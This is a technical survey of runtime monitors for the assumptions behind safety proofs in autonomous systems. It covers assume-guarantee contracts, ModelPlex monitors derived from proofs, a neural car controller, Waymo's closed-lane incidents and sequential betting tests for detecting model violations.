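| In any 2 seconds, at most one of the 20 readings is off by more than 0.5 m. | Nothing on board can supply the true distance. |
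| In any 2 seconds, at most one of the 20 readings differs by more than 0.45 m from a laser rangefinder's. | It relies on the rangefinder. |

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable as well as falsifiable, which rules out the second version.

The bound and the time window have to match the proof. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs less than 2 seconds to react and stop, so at most one bad reading can occur in that time. That reading can keep the vehicle at full speed for one extra interval, which adds 1 m to the distance it needs, and the error in the other readings can add another 0.5 m. The controller may hold its speed only while the camera reads more than 10.8 m, instead of the original 9.3 m. If someone later relaxes the monitor to allow two bad readings, the controller needs another metre.

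The limit of 0.45 m allows for a rangefinder that may be wrong by up to 0.05 m. If the two instruments differ by no more than 0.45 m, the camera's error can't exceed 0.5 m. The monitor will occasionally raise an alarm when the camera's error is within 0.5 m, but it won't miss a larger error while the rangefinder works. The rangefinder's accuracy is a new assumption, though a narrower one that a technician can test on a bench.

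### Contracts between components

Engineers who build a system from parts often write such conditions as *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract is a pair (A, G), which means that a component guarantees G provided that its surroundings satisfy A. The vehicle might have two:

- **Camera:** if there is enough light and the lens is clean, at most one of any 20 consecutive readings is off by more than 0.5 m.
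- **Controller:** if the readings are that accurate, the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² and the obstacle stays still, the vehicle stops in time.

The camera guarantees the accuracy that the controller assumes. The two contracts would also be compatible if the camera were accurate to 0.3 m, but not if it were accurate only to 0.8 m. The combined system still assumes good light, a clean lens, working brakes and a stationary obstacle, and no component guarantees any of these.

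According to Li and colleagues, assume-guarantee frameworks are the most common way to formalise assumptions, but they treat assumptions as statements to prove rather than as a link to the informal world. This works for assumptions that one part of a system makes about another. Assumptions about the system's environment, such as its lighting and floors, have to be checked by measurement, and engineers can derive monitors for this from the proof itself.

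Contracts also help engineers locate faults. A camera's contract might guarantee accurate distances only in good light. If the system records the light level along with the readings, engineers can tell whether a wrong distance broke the contract or was measured in the dark, where the contract doesn't apply.

Circular contracts, in which each component assumes what the other guarantees, need more care. Suppose the camera is guaranteed to be accurate only below 12 m/s, and the controller is guaranteed to keep the speed below 12 m/s only if the camera is accurate. Both contracts are satisfied even if the vehicle is going faster than 12 m/s and the camera is inaccurate. To rule this out, a proof has to show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each one holds at the next moment if the other has held until now.

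### When a violation leaves a trace

An assumption is *monitorable* if every violation eventually gives the system a finite record of observations that could not have occurred if the assumption were true.

"A reading arrives at least every 0.1 s" passes this test, because a clock reveals any late reading. The last version of the camera assumption also passes, since two seconds of readings are enough to show a violation. An uncertainty set can pass too. If the model allows braking rates from 3 to 6 m/s² and an accurate speed sensor shows only 2 m/s² under full braking, the assumption is false. But this check works only while the vehicle is braking, so driving onto a wet patch at constant speed provides no evidence about the brakes.

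A running system can check the assumption "each reading has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong" only statistically. If the assumption holds and errors are independent, the chance that three of the first ten readings are wrong is about 1 in 9,000. No finite record can contradict the assumption outright, so the monitor has to raise an alarm when the record becomes too improbable, and someone has to choose an acceptable false-alarm probability.

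The same is true of *probability intervals*, which are uncertainty sets for probabilities. Suppose the manager of the warehouse ramp assumes that the chance of another parcel each minute is between 0.35 and 0.45. If the real chance is 0.55, a simple statistical test needs a few hundred minutes to detect the violation, but if it is 0.46, the test needs roughly 20,000 minutes. An interval from 0 to 1 would never cause an alarm, because it contains every possible probability.

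A running system cannot detect a violation of the assumption "anyone who blocks the vehicle's path will eventually move", because however long a person has been standing there, they may still move later. Adding a deadline, such as five minutes, makes the assumption checkable.

A running system cannot check the assumption "There are no glass doors in the warehouse" if neither its camera nor its rangefinder can detect glass. Adding an ultrasonic sensor might make the assumption checkable, so whether an assumption can be monitored depends on the equipment as well as the wording. Some assumptions cannot be checked with any available sensor.

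### Violations that predict accidents

A monitor can correctly report whether an assumption holds and still predict danger poorly. For example, the bouncing ball that loses speed violates its model at every bounce but is safe. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) examines when a failed assumption predicts harm and how to combine several uncertain monitors.

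They call an assumption *sufficient* if a verifier proves that the model is safe in every run that meets the assumption. To find one, they divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, run the verifier on each box, and combine the boxes where it proves safety.

An assumption is *safety-relevant* up to a bound e₂ if, among the model's runs that violate it, at most a fraction e₂ are safe. The model must also be safety-relevant: among the real runs that it can't produce, at most a fraction e₁ may be safe. The theorem is then

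P(safe | the run is outside the model or violates the assumption) ≤ e₁ + e₂

With e₁ = 3 per cent and e₂ = 5 per cent, at most 8 per cent of these runs are safe. (If both figures refer to the same mix of runs, the limit is really 5 per cent, because each run belongs to only one of the two groups and the overall figure is an average.)

The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that a run stays safe without help after the assumption is violated. A low limit makes the monitor's alarms more useful, because the vehicle will probably fail if nothing intervenes. If a monitor correctly detects 100 violations and the limit is 8 per cent, at least 92 of those runs can be expected to end badly without help. If the limit is 90 per cent, the monitor may detect violations just as accurately, but as many as 90 of the 100 alarms could concern runs that would have been safe anyway.

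Judging a monitor by how well its alarms predict accidents favours fragile systems. When a designer adds a generous safety margin, more violations of the assumption become harmless, so the alarms predict accidents less well, even though they still correctly warn that the proof no longer applies.

Making a model easy to verify also conflicts with making it relevant to safety. A model without measurement noise is easier to verify, but a monitor would reject it almost constantly on a real system. Ruchkin and colleagues started with simple models and extended them step by step, as long as the verifier could still handle them.

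### Splitting an assumption between monitors

The full assumption behind a safety proof is usually too complicated for one monitor. It may cover where the system starts, how it moves and how its sensor readings relate to its true state. Ruchkin and colleagues split it into parts and join them in a logical formula, such as "A₁ and A₂", or "A₁ or A₂" for two redundant sensors. The formula must imply the original assumption but may be stricter, which makes the combined monitor more cautious.

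Each part of the assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the part holds. This estimate is called the *confidence*. The monitor is well calibrated if the part holds in 80 per cent of the cases where the confidence is 0.8. Raw monitors often aren't well calibrated, so the researchers use recorded data to rescale their outputs.

If both parts of an assumption have to hold, the simplest method is to multiply their confidences. For example, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Two conditions are never more likely to hold together than the less likely one is alone, so a plain average, which would give 0.85, can't be right.

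Multiplying the parts' probabilities is exact if the parts are independent. Ruchkin and colleagues consider independence a cautious simplification unless the violations share a cause. That exception makes sense for redundant sensors. If two cameras each work 90 per cent of the time, at least one works 99 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but only 90 per cent if they always fail together, for example because of fog. When both parts must hold, however, a shared cause makes the product *more* cautious, because it gives 81 per cent when the true figure is 90.

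The theorems about combined monitors apply to assumptions with two parts and require several conditions, including a form of independence. If the product of the two monitors' confidences is x and each monitor's calibration error is at most e, the chance that both parts hold is at least (x − e)² when x is greater than e. This guarantee is weak, since even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a product of 0.5 guarantees only a 0.25 chance that both parts hold.

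A further theorem shows that if the combined confidence differs from the true chance that the assumptions hold by e₃ on average, it differs from the true chance of safety by at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃ on average. The limit on overconfidence doesn't require safety relevance. If a monitor's confidence never exceeds the true chance that the assumptions hold, it never exceeds the true chance of safety, because the system is safe whenever they hold.

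### A car on a hill and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it first had to gather speed on the opposite slope. The car counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. Assumption A₁ was that the starting position and sensor errors lay in the region the verifier had approved, and A₂ was that the car moved as the model predicted for the gentler of two possible hills. The researchers recorded 2,002 runs.

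The other was an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. It counted as safe if it would stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. It approached the pipe and had to turn sharply. A₁ was that its current position and heading lay in the approved region. The monitor for A₁ tracked many possible positions and headings, weighted each by how well it fitted the readings, and calculated the weighted share that lay inside the region. A₂ was that the last four observations were consistent with the model. The 194 runs used a detailed simulator in place of the real vehicle. In each run, there was a 33 per cent chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn, which violated A₂.

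When the assumptions did not hold, the car stayed safe in 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6 per cent, so violations were good predictors of unsafe outcomes, especially for the underwater vehicle.

In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. "Error" is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the cases are safe.

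| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: error | Underwater: ranking | Underwater: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| A₂ only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Product squared | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

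The product clearly beat both single monitors for the car, but under water it was only slightly better than the monitor for A₁. Logistic regression and Bayesian updating need data in which both monitors ran together, so teams can't develop the monitors separately.

The researchers also tried a more cautious calibration that penalises overconfidence. In the underwater test, the product had overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points in its worst confidence band. With the cautious calibration, it typically understated that chance in every band, but its average error rose from 11 to 31 points. For the car, the worst overstatement hardly changed.

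Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final decision about safety. This seems right, particularly since they calibrated the monitors on the same kinds of fault they used in the tests. A confidence of 0.9 could mean something else under a different fault.

### World models that report their own limits

These monitors are separate from the world model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the world model itself should provide information about where it stops being valid, by passing its uncertainty and any unsupported premises to a safety filter. Before acting, the system would check whether its observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether the evidence supports the estimated risk, and whether a backup is feasible.

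If the evidence is insufficient, the system could change its plan, wait, give up the manoeuvre or collect more information. A car whose view is blocked at a left turn could creep forward until it can see, and a humanoid robot on an uncertain floor could probe it with a foot before stepping. The braking vehicle could briefly test its brakes while the obstacle is still far away, so that it has evidence about whether the floor is wet before it needs full braking power.

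*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that today's learned world models predict well but often leave operating assumptions and safety limits outside the model. A car has to detect that visibility has dropped and determine what this means for safe driving, which takes more than a model that has learned that collisions are more common in fog. Zou also warns that perception software, simulators, monitors and safety cases may interpret the limits differently, as would happen if the vehicle's proof assumed a camera error of 0.5 m while its monitor allowed 0.8 m.

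Neither proposal includes experiments. Like the guardrail that had no theory about oil, such a model can't warn of a hazard it can't represent, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better calibration wouldn't help.

### Waymo's closed lanes

An operational design domain is a set of assumptions about a system's surroundings, and each one has to be written so that the system can check it while running. A speed limit is easy to check because a car measures its own speed. "Good visibility" has to be defined as a distance, and the car needs a way to measure it. "No lanes closed for construction" is already precise, since a lane is either open or closed, but the car may still fail to recognise a closure.

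Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States have had this problem repeatedly. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In late July, Waymo was about to return to Bay Area freeways with software meant to handle closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

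On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway service elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

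Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes three cars entering lanes closed off by cones a few days later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and on 30 November the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

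The eleven incidents show that a violation can be in plain view of a car's sensors without the software recognising it. We can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many closures the cars avoided. An alarm that relied on the car's software would probably miss the same cones and stay silent. A separate source, such as the road authority's list of planned closures, could catch some of these errors, though it wouldn't include a police car weaving across the lanes.

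California wants evidence that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. In the meantime, the cars don't carry passengers on freeways at all. This replaces a condition that they sometimes failed to recognise with one that they can check against a map, though it rules out open freeway lanes as well as closed ones.

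## Monitors derived from the proof

An engineer who chooses a monitor's limits by hand, as in the camera example, can make a mistake that lets violations through. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead uses a theorem prover to compute the monitor from the verified model and to prove what follows when measurements pass the check.

ModelPlex checks whether the system still behaves like the model. A monitor on the safety specification itself would raise an alarm only when the distance reaches zero, which is too late. Monitoring the proof's *invariant*, the statement that stays true from step to step, is hardly better. For the braking vehicle, the invariant is that the margin is positive, and once the margin is gone, full braking no longer prevents a crash. The system can stop behaving like the model while the margin is still positive, so ModelPlex can raise an alarm earlier.

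### From the model to a formula

ModelPlex needs the model in the form of a program that mixes control choices with physics. For the vehicle, one step of this program is:

1. Choose the acceleration a. Braking (a = −b) is always allowed, and holding the speed (a = 0) is allowed only if d > vT + v²/(2b).
2. Set a clock t to zero.
3. Let the vehicle move for at most T seconds. The distance d falls at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate a but never drops below zero.

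The program leaves open which permitted action the controller takes and exactly how long each step lasts. The safety proof covers every possibility:

start → [step*] safe

The star means "any number of steps", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A monitor needs the opposite kind of statement, about at least one run, for which the logic uses angle brackets. If d, v, a and t are the previous values and d⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ the new ones, the condition is

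⟨step⟩ (d = d⁺ and v = v⁺ and a = a⁺ and t = t⁺)

This is true if at least one run of the model leads from the previous values to the new ones. A small on-board computer can't evaluate it quickly, because it still contains choices and differential equations. The prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It turns the choice between braking and holding into an "or", copies the condition for holding, and replaces the equations of motion with their solution. The solution applies for some unknown duration, which the clock reading t⁺ supplies. The prover drops whatever it can prove for all values, and the rest becomes the monitor:

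- a⁺ = −b, or a⁺ = 0 and d > vT + v²/(2b)
- v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺
- d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, v ≥ 0 and v⁺ ≥ 0

Suppose the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, with T = 0.1 s and b = 6 m/s².

| Action | Next measurement | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 m/s and 19 m after 0.1 s | Pass | |
| Brake | 9.4 m/s and 19.03 m after 0.1 s | Pass | |
| Brake | 9.7 m/s and 19.02 m after 0.1 s | Alarm | Wet floor |
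| Hold | 10 m/s and 18.8 m after 0.1 s | Alarm | The obstacle is approaching at 2 m/s |
| Hold | 10 m/s and 18.5 m after 0.15 s | Alarm | The controller ran late |

So a single formula covers the brakes, the obstacle and the timing, and nobody had to write a separate test for each.

Evaluating the formula takes time proportional to its length, though the prover's work beforehand can take far longer. Computers round numbers, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with small intervals that contain the exact values, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. Platzer describes a tool, VeriPhy, that turns such monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs.

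### What a passed check proves

The main theorem is that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, the system is safe now and the invariant still holds. Each passed check shows that the model allows that step, so the whole history is a possible run of the model. The safety proof covers every such run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, says that the new state "inherits the safety proof".

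The theorem covers the present state, and future states only as long as the system keeps behaving like the model. Suppose the vehicle is rolling across the wet patch at 10 m/s, 12 m from the obstacle. Every check passes, because the vehicle hasn't braked yet. The distance is positive, and so is the margin calculated with b = 6 m/s². But the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

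### Before and after the action

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which differ in when they run and what they check.

The *controller monitor* uses only the part of the formula about the decision, and it runs before the command reaches the brakes. If an unverified controller commands the vehicle to hold its speed 9 m from the obstacle, the monitor rejects the command and the vehicle brakes instead. Mitsch and Platzer later proved that this replacement preserves the invariant, provided that the physics follows the model.

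The *model monitor* uses the whole formula, so it has to wait for the next measurement. On the wet patch, the vehicle starts braking 8.3 m from the obstacle. A tenth of a second later its speed is 9.7 m/s instead of 9.4, and the alarm goes off. By then the vehicle is 7.3 m from the obstacle and needs 15.7 m to stop.

A theorem covers this case too, but it only shows that a fallback would preserve the invariant if it took over in the last state that passed the check and the physics followed the model from then on. A real vehicle has already left that state when the alarm goes off, and the same researchers write that "there is no way of reverting time".

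The *prediction monitor* reduces this problem by checking, before the controller acts, whether the invariant would still hold one control cycle later under every deviation up to a stated size. If the real acceleration may differ from the chosen one by up to 0.5 m/s², a vehicle trying to hold 10 m/s could reach 10.05 m/s by the next cycle. The prediction monitor therefore requires 9.42 m instead of 9.33 m before it lets the vehicle hold its speed.

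These 9 cm are enough for one cycle but not for brakes that are permanently too weak. Braking at 5.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 9.1 m to stop, and it might start braking with only 8.4 m left. A designer who expects such brakes has to put the lower value into the model. Some bound on the deviation is necessary, because without one the real system could do anything between two measurements.

### Noisy sensors and imperfect actuators

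The 2016 method can already include known disturbances in the model, so that ordinary noise doesn't set off constant alarms. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to quantities the system can't observe directly. Its monitors check whether any possible true values would explain the measurements.

If the model uses an uncertainty set for the braking rate, the monitor accepts an observed drop in speed when some rate in the set could explain it. By the theorem for actuators, the invariant is preserved when this check passes, as long as the safety proof covers the whole set.

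Sensor readings are harder to check because the monitor knows neither the old true value nor the new one. Suppose each distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 m. A vehicle that holds 10 m/s gets 1 m closer in each cycle, but its readings can fall by anything from 0 to 2 m. A passed check preserves the invariant only if the controller is cautious enough to keep it true for every distance compatible with the reading. The prover establishes this in advance, so the monitor only has to find one pair of old and new distances that could explain the readings.

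Comparing only neighbouring readings lets small discrepancies add up. If each reading can be wrong by up to Δ, then after n passed checks the true value can differ from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1). For the vehicle, that is 11 m after one second.

A *rolling estimator* fixes this by tracking the range of true values consistent with all readings so far. Suppose another aircraft flies at a constant speed, and a sensor with an error of at most 0.1 reports 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74. Consecutive readings differ by 0.12, which is within the permitted 0.2, so the simpler monitor raises no alarm. But the first reading allows true speeds from 0.40 to 0.60, and the second narrows this to 0.52 to 0.60. The third requires at least 0.64, so no constant speed is consistent with all three, and the rolling monitor raises an alarm.

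All these sensor theorems assume that sensor errors stay within the stated bound. If the vehicle's distance sensor always reads 5 m too high, its readings still fall by 1 m per cycle, as the model predicts, so both monitors pass every step until the vehicle hits the obstacle. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to other software that compares several sensors.

In simulations with random disturbances, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With noisy sensors on a simulated water tank, 94 per cent of the steps that passed were free of violations, and 93 per cent of the violation-free steps passed. The missed violations are consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that the invariant holds but not that every deviation triggers an alarm.

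Aircraft that fly in circles follow equations whose solutions don't fit the simple arithmetic used above. For such systems, the 2018 method checks only that the motion stays within the region that the safety proof relied on. It therefore allows some deviations from an exact path that don't affect safety.

### A neural network on the highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies ModelPlex to a simulated car whose neural network chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. KeYmaera X is the theorem prover that implements this logic. The proof covers a single lane with one other car, which may brake or accelerate at any time within its physical limits. It shows that the two cars never collide, however long the trip lasts.

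When the network's car is behind, the monitor always accepts braking. It accepts holding the speed if

x + vT + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the network's car, y and w are those of the car in front, and L is a car's length. The weakest braking assumed for the network's car is b, and the strongest assumed for the car in front is B. If both cars brake, the one behind must stop before it reaches the other. If the front car is stationary and has no length, the condition is the same as the one for the braking vehicle.

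The researchers used this formula to monitor the network and to search for inputs that lead it to an unsafe decision. They then simulated one example from each unsafe region they found.

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

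The first network's training rarely included a car braking hard. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs in which the car in front braked hard. There were no crashes when a monitor overrode the network's unsafe decisions, or when a shield picked the safe action the network ranked highest.

The network retrained with emergency braking is the more worrying case. It completed 1,000 test runs with emergency braking without a crash, yet the search still found thousands of situations in which it would crash. In 221 of these, the simulated car crashed even when it made an emergency stop instead of following the network, although the proof rules this out. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, the emergency stop prevented the collision, but the network's own choices still led to a crash in almost all cases.

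The study also shows that matching a model to even a simulated world can be hard. In the simulator's original set-up, the "brake" command lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. Prebet and colleagues found this by inspecting the set-up by hand, and trained their networks to control acceleration directly instead.

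Even then, the simulated motion differed from the model so often that a full model monitor would have disabled the shield most of the time, since this type of shield intervenes only while the motion fits the model. The researchers therefore reduced the model monitor to a check that the cars were still in a state covered by the invariant. They also had to widen the check's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced impossible speeds. The 1,000 runs without a crash are good evidence that vetoing decisions works, but because the physical check was relaxed, the proof doesn't fully cover the simulated car.

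When a model doesn't fit, engineers can also try to repair it. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes changing the equations, the control software and the safety proof together, so that the new model has its own proof.

### Monitors for contracts

Software components have a similar problem when their contracts make assumptions about input. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a monitor to the component's code, so that the component either receives acceptable input or raises an alarm. The paper's example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. The program's contract assumes that each line contains one point, with a time, a latitude and a longitude, and that the times never go backwards.

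A library processes this input before it reaches the monitor and may remove details such as line breaks, so the monitor has to check a different condition, which Sokolsky and colleagues call the *internal assumption*. Proving that the component satisfies its contract doesn't show that the internal assumption matches the original one. They therefore need a second proof, which includes a model of what the library does to the input, to show that input satisfying the contract never triggers an alarm.

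ModelPlex's theorem shows that a passed check implies safety, although its monitors may reject some harmless steps. The contract monitor, by contrast, may accept bad input but never rejects good input.

Whether it does can depend on how the program reads the data. One version of the GPS program reads number by number, and another reads line by line. Suppose an upgraded sensor adds the altitude to the end of each point. The first version reads the altitude as the next point's time and that point's time as its latitude, which will probably cause a stream of alarms. The second ignores the extra number and works correctly.

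If the line breaks disappear instead, the first version still works. The second reads the whole journey as one line, so it uses only the first point and calculates the wrong distance. No alarm goes off, because that point has a valid time, latitude and longitude. A count of the points at the end of the data would reveal the loss, but someone would have to think of adding it to the format.

### Variables outside the model

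A monitor derived from a proof checks only the variables in the model, which is often convenient. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their water-tank monitor remains correct however much the water temperature changes, because neither the model nor the safety condition includes temperature.

A hazard that the model omits can still cause an alarm if it affects one of the model's variables. The vehicle's model has no variable for water on the floor, but water weakens the braking, which affects the measured speed. A person who steps into the vehicle's path from the side may affect none of the variables. If the sensor keeps measuring the distance to the original obstacle, d, v, a and t still fit the model, and every check passes. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only that obstacle. To protect the person, the designers would have to add people to the model, redo the safety proof and install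 a sensor that detects people.

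## Statistical monitors for probabilistic world models

ModelPlex can raise an alarm after a single step because its models rule out some steps. A probabilistic model rules out very little, so its monitor has to collect weak evidence over many steps.

### Testing by betting

Several recent monitors test a world model by placing imaginary bets against it. Kurečka and colleagues describe a general scheme in which the monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, it assigns a factor to every possible outcome, then multiplies its wealth by the factor for the outcome that occurs. The factors form a *fair bet* if their expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. For a probability of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

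If the model is right, fair bets can't increase the wealth on average, however cleverly the monitor chooses them. Ville's inequality, which also supports the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, then gives

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The reasoning is the same as for barrier certificates. If the monitor raises an alarm and stops betting once its wealth reaches 20, its average final wealth under a correct model is at most 1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the run lasts.

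Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every monitor with a valid false-alarm bound, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm at least as early on every possible history, so weighing evidence by betting need not delay detection. The theorem covers models whose uncertainty sets have flat sides, including all models that give an interval for each probability.

### A grid with an unexpected wind

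In the running example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, a move reaches the intended cell with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. In reality, wind blows to the right, so rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95. Suppose the agent always moves right.

The best bet multiplies wealth by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.118, after a success and by 0.05/0.15, or about 0.333, after a slip. The bet is fair because its expected factor is 1 if moves succeed with probability 0.85, and less than 1 for every smaller probability in the interval.

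Because the wealth is a product, it is easier to follow its logarithm, which is a sum. A success adds 0.111 and a slip subtracts 1.099, so one slip cancels about ten successes. The average gain per step is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.051

An alarm at α = 5 per cent requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 59 steps.

A bolder bet would pay 1/0.85 after a success and nothing after a slip. It is also fair, and its average factor under the real wind is 1.12, compared with 1.08 for the best bet. But it loses everything at the first slip, so the average logarithm of the factor is a better way to choose a bet than the average factor.

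### How fast any test can be

The gain of 0.051 is a *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a true distribution q and a model distribution p, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In the example, q gives a success probability of 0.95, and p gives 0.85, the closest value the model allows.

No fair bet can grow faster than this. Multiplying each factor by the probability p(x) gives numbers r(x) that add up to at most 1, so a bet amounts to a guess r about the true probabilities q, with factors r(x)/p(x). Its average gain is D(q‖p) minus a penalty for the difference between r and q, which is zero only if r = q. Kurečka and colleagues also work out a simpler bet with factors of 1.1 and 0.4, which amounts to guessing a success probability of about 0.935. It gains 0.045 per step and needs about 67 steps.

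The limit also applies to tests that don't involve betting. For independent observations, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that every test with false-alarm probability α needs on average at least ln(1/α)/D observations, where D is the smallest relative entropy between the truth and any distribution the model allows. For the grid, this gives the following minimum averages:

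| True success probability | D | Steps at α = 5% | Steps at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0507 | 59 | 136 |
| 0.90 | 0.0109 | 275 | 634 |
| 0.86 | 0.0004 | 7,500 | 17,300 |

Reducing the false-alarm probability by a factor of 50 multiplies the waiting time by only 2.3. Small deviations take far longer to detect, and they can still matter for safety. On the warehouse ramp, raising the probability of another parcel from 0.40 to 0.45 more than triples the risk of blocking the exit, but even the fastest test needs about 580 minutes of observations on average to detect the change.

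### When the wind starts later

A monitor usually has to detect when a model that used to be right becomes wrong. Suppose 75 per cent of moves succeed for the first 100 steps, as the model allows, and then the wind starts. Before the wind starts, the same bet loses 0.191 in log wealth per step, leaving about five billionths of its initial wealth. Recovering this loss and gaining another 3.0 in log wealth then takes about 436 steps instead of 59.

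One repair is to keep some of the wealth in reserve. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) starts new bets at regular intervals and gives each a share of the initial wealth of 1. In the paper's example, the first bet receives 61 per cent, the second 15 per cent, the third 7 per cent, and so on, so the reserve never runs out. Moving wealth from the reserve into a bet leaves the total unchanged, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. If the monitor starts a new bet every 50 steps, the third starts at the same time as the wind and needs about 112 steps to grow from 0.07 to 20.

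*CUSUM*, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for continuous inspection, resets the monitor's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so the monitor never has to recover large losses before it can raise an alarm. But each reset adds wealth that didn't come from the monitor's bets, so Ville's inequality no longer applies, and a false alarm becomes certain if the monitor runs for long enough. Engineers therefore use a different guarantee, the *average run length*, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm if nothing changes.

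Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended this approach to models that allow many distributions and to data that aren't independent. One type of *e-detector* opens a new account with a wealth of 1 at every step and adds up all the accounts:

new total = (old total + 1) × factor for the latest outcome

After t steps, the detector has received t units of wealth, so its expected total is at most t while the model is right. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches b, the average run length before a false alarm is at least b steps. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that, after a change, the alarm comes no later than it would if the detector used only the account opened at the moment of the change.

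To guarantee an average of 10,000 steps between false alarms, the account opened when the wind starts has to grow from 1 to 10,000, which takes about 182 steps. There is little room for improvement, because *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that when the average number of steps between false alarms, γ, is large, the average delay at the least favourable time of change is at least about ln γ divided by the relative entropy.

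A detector can have an average run length of 10,000 steps and still raise a false alarm immediately in half of all runs, if it takes 20,000 steps to raise one in the others. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) rules this out for e-detectors by showing that their chance of a false alarm within t steps is at most t/b. With b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps is at most 1 per cent.

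The table gives the approximate delay from the start of the wind to the alarm. All three methods use the bet that is best for this wind.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Wind starts after 100 steps | Wind starts after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous bet | At most 5% over the whole run | 436 | 37,800 |
| New bets from a reserve every 50 steps | At most 5% over the whole run | 112 | 278 |
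| E-detector with b = 10,000 | On average, at least 10,000 steps before a false alarm | 182 | 182 |

An e-detector makes sense if an occasional false alarm does little harm, such as making a warehouse robot pause for a minute. If a false alarm does serious harm, the reserve is safer, though its delay increases slowly with time. For a run of known length, an e-detector can also give the stricter guarantee. Over 10,000 steps, a bound of 5 per cent requires b = 200,000, which gives a delay of about 241 steps.

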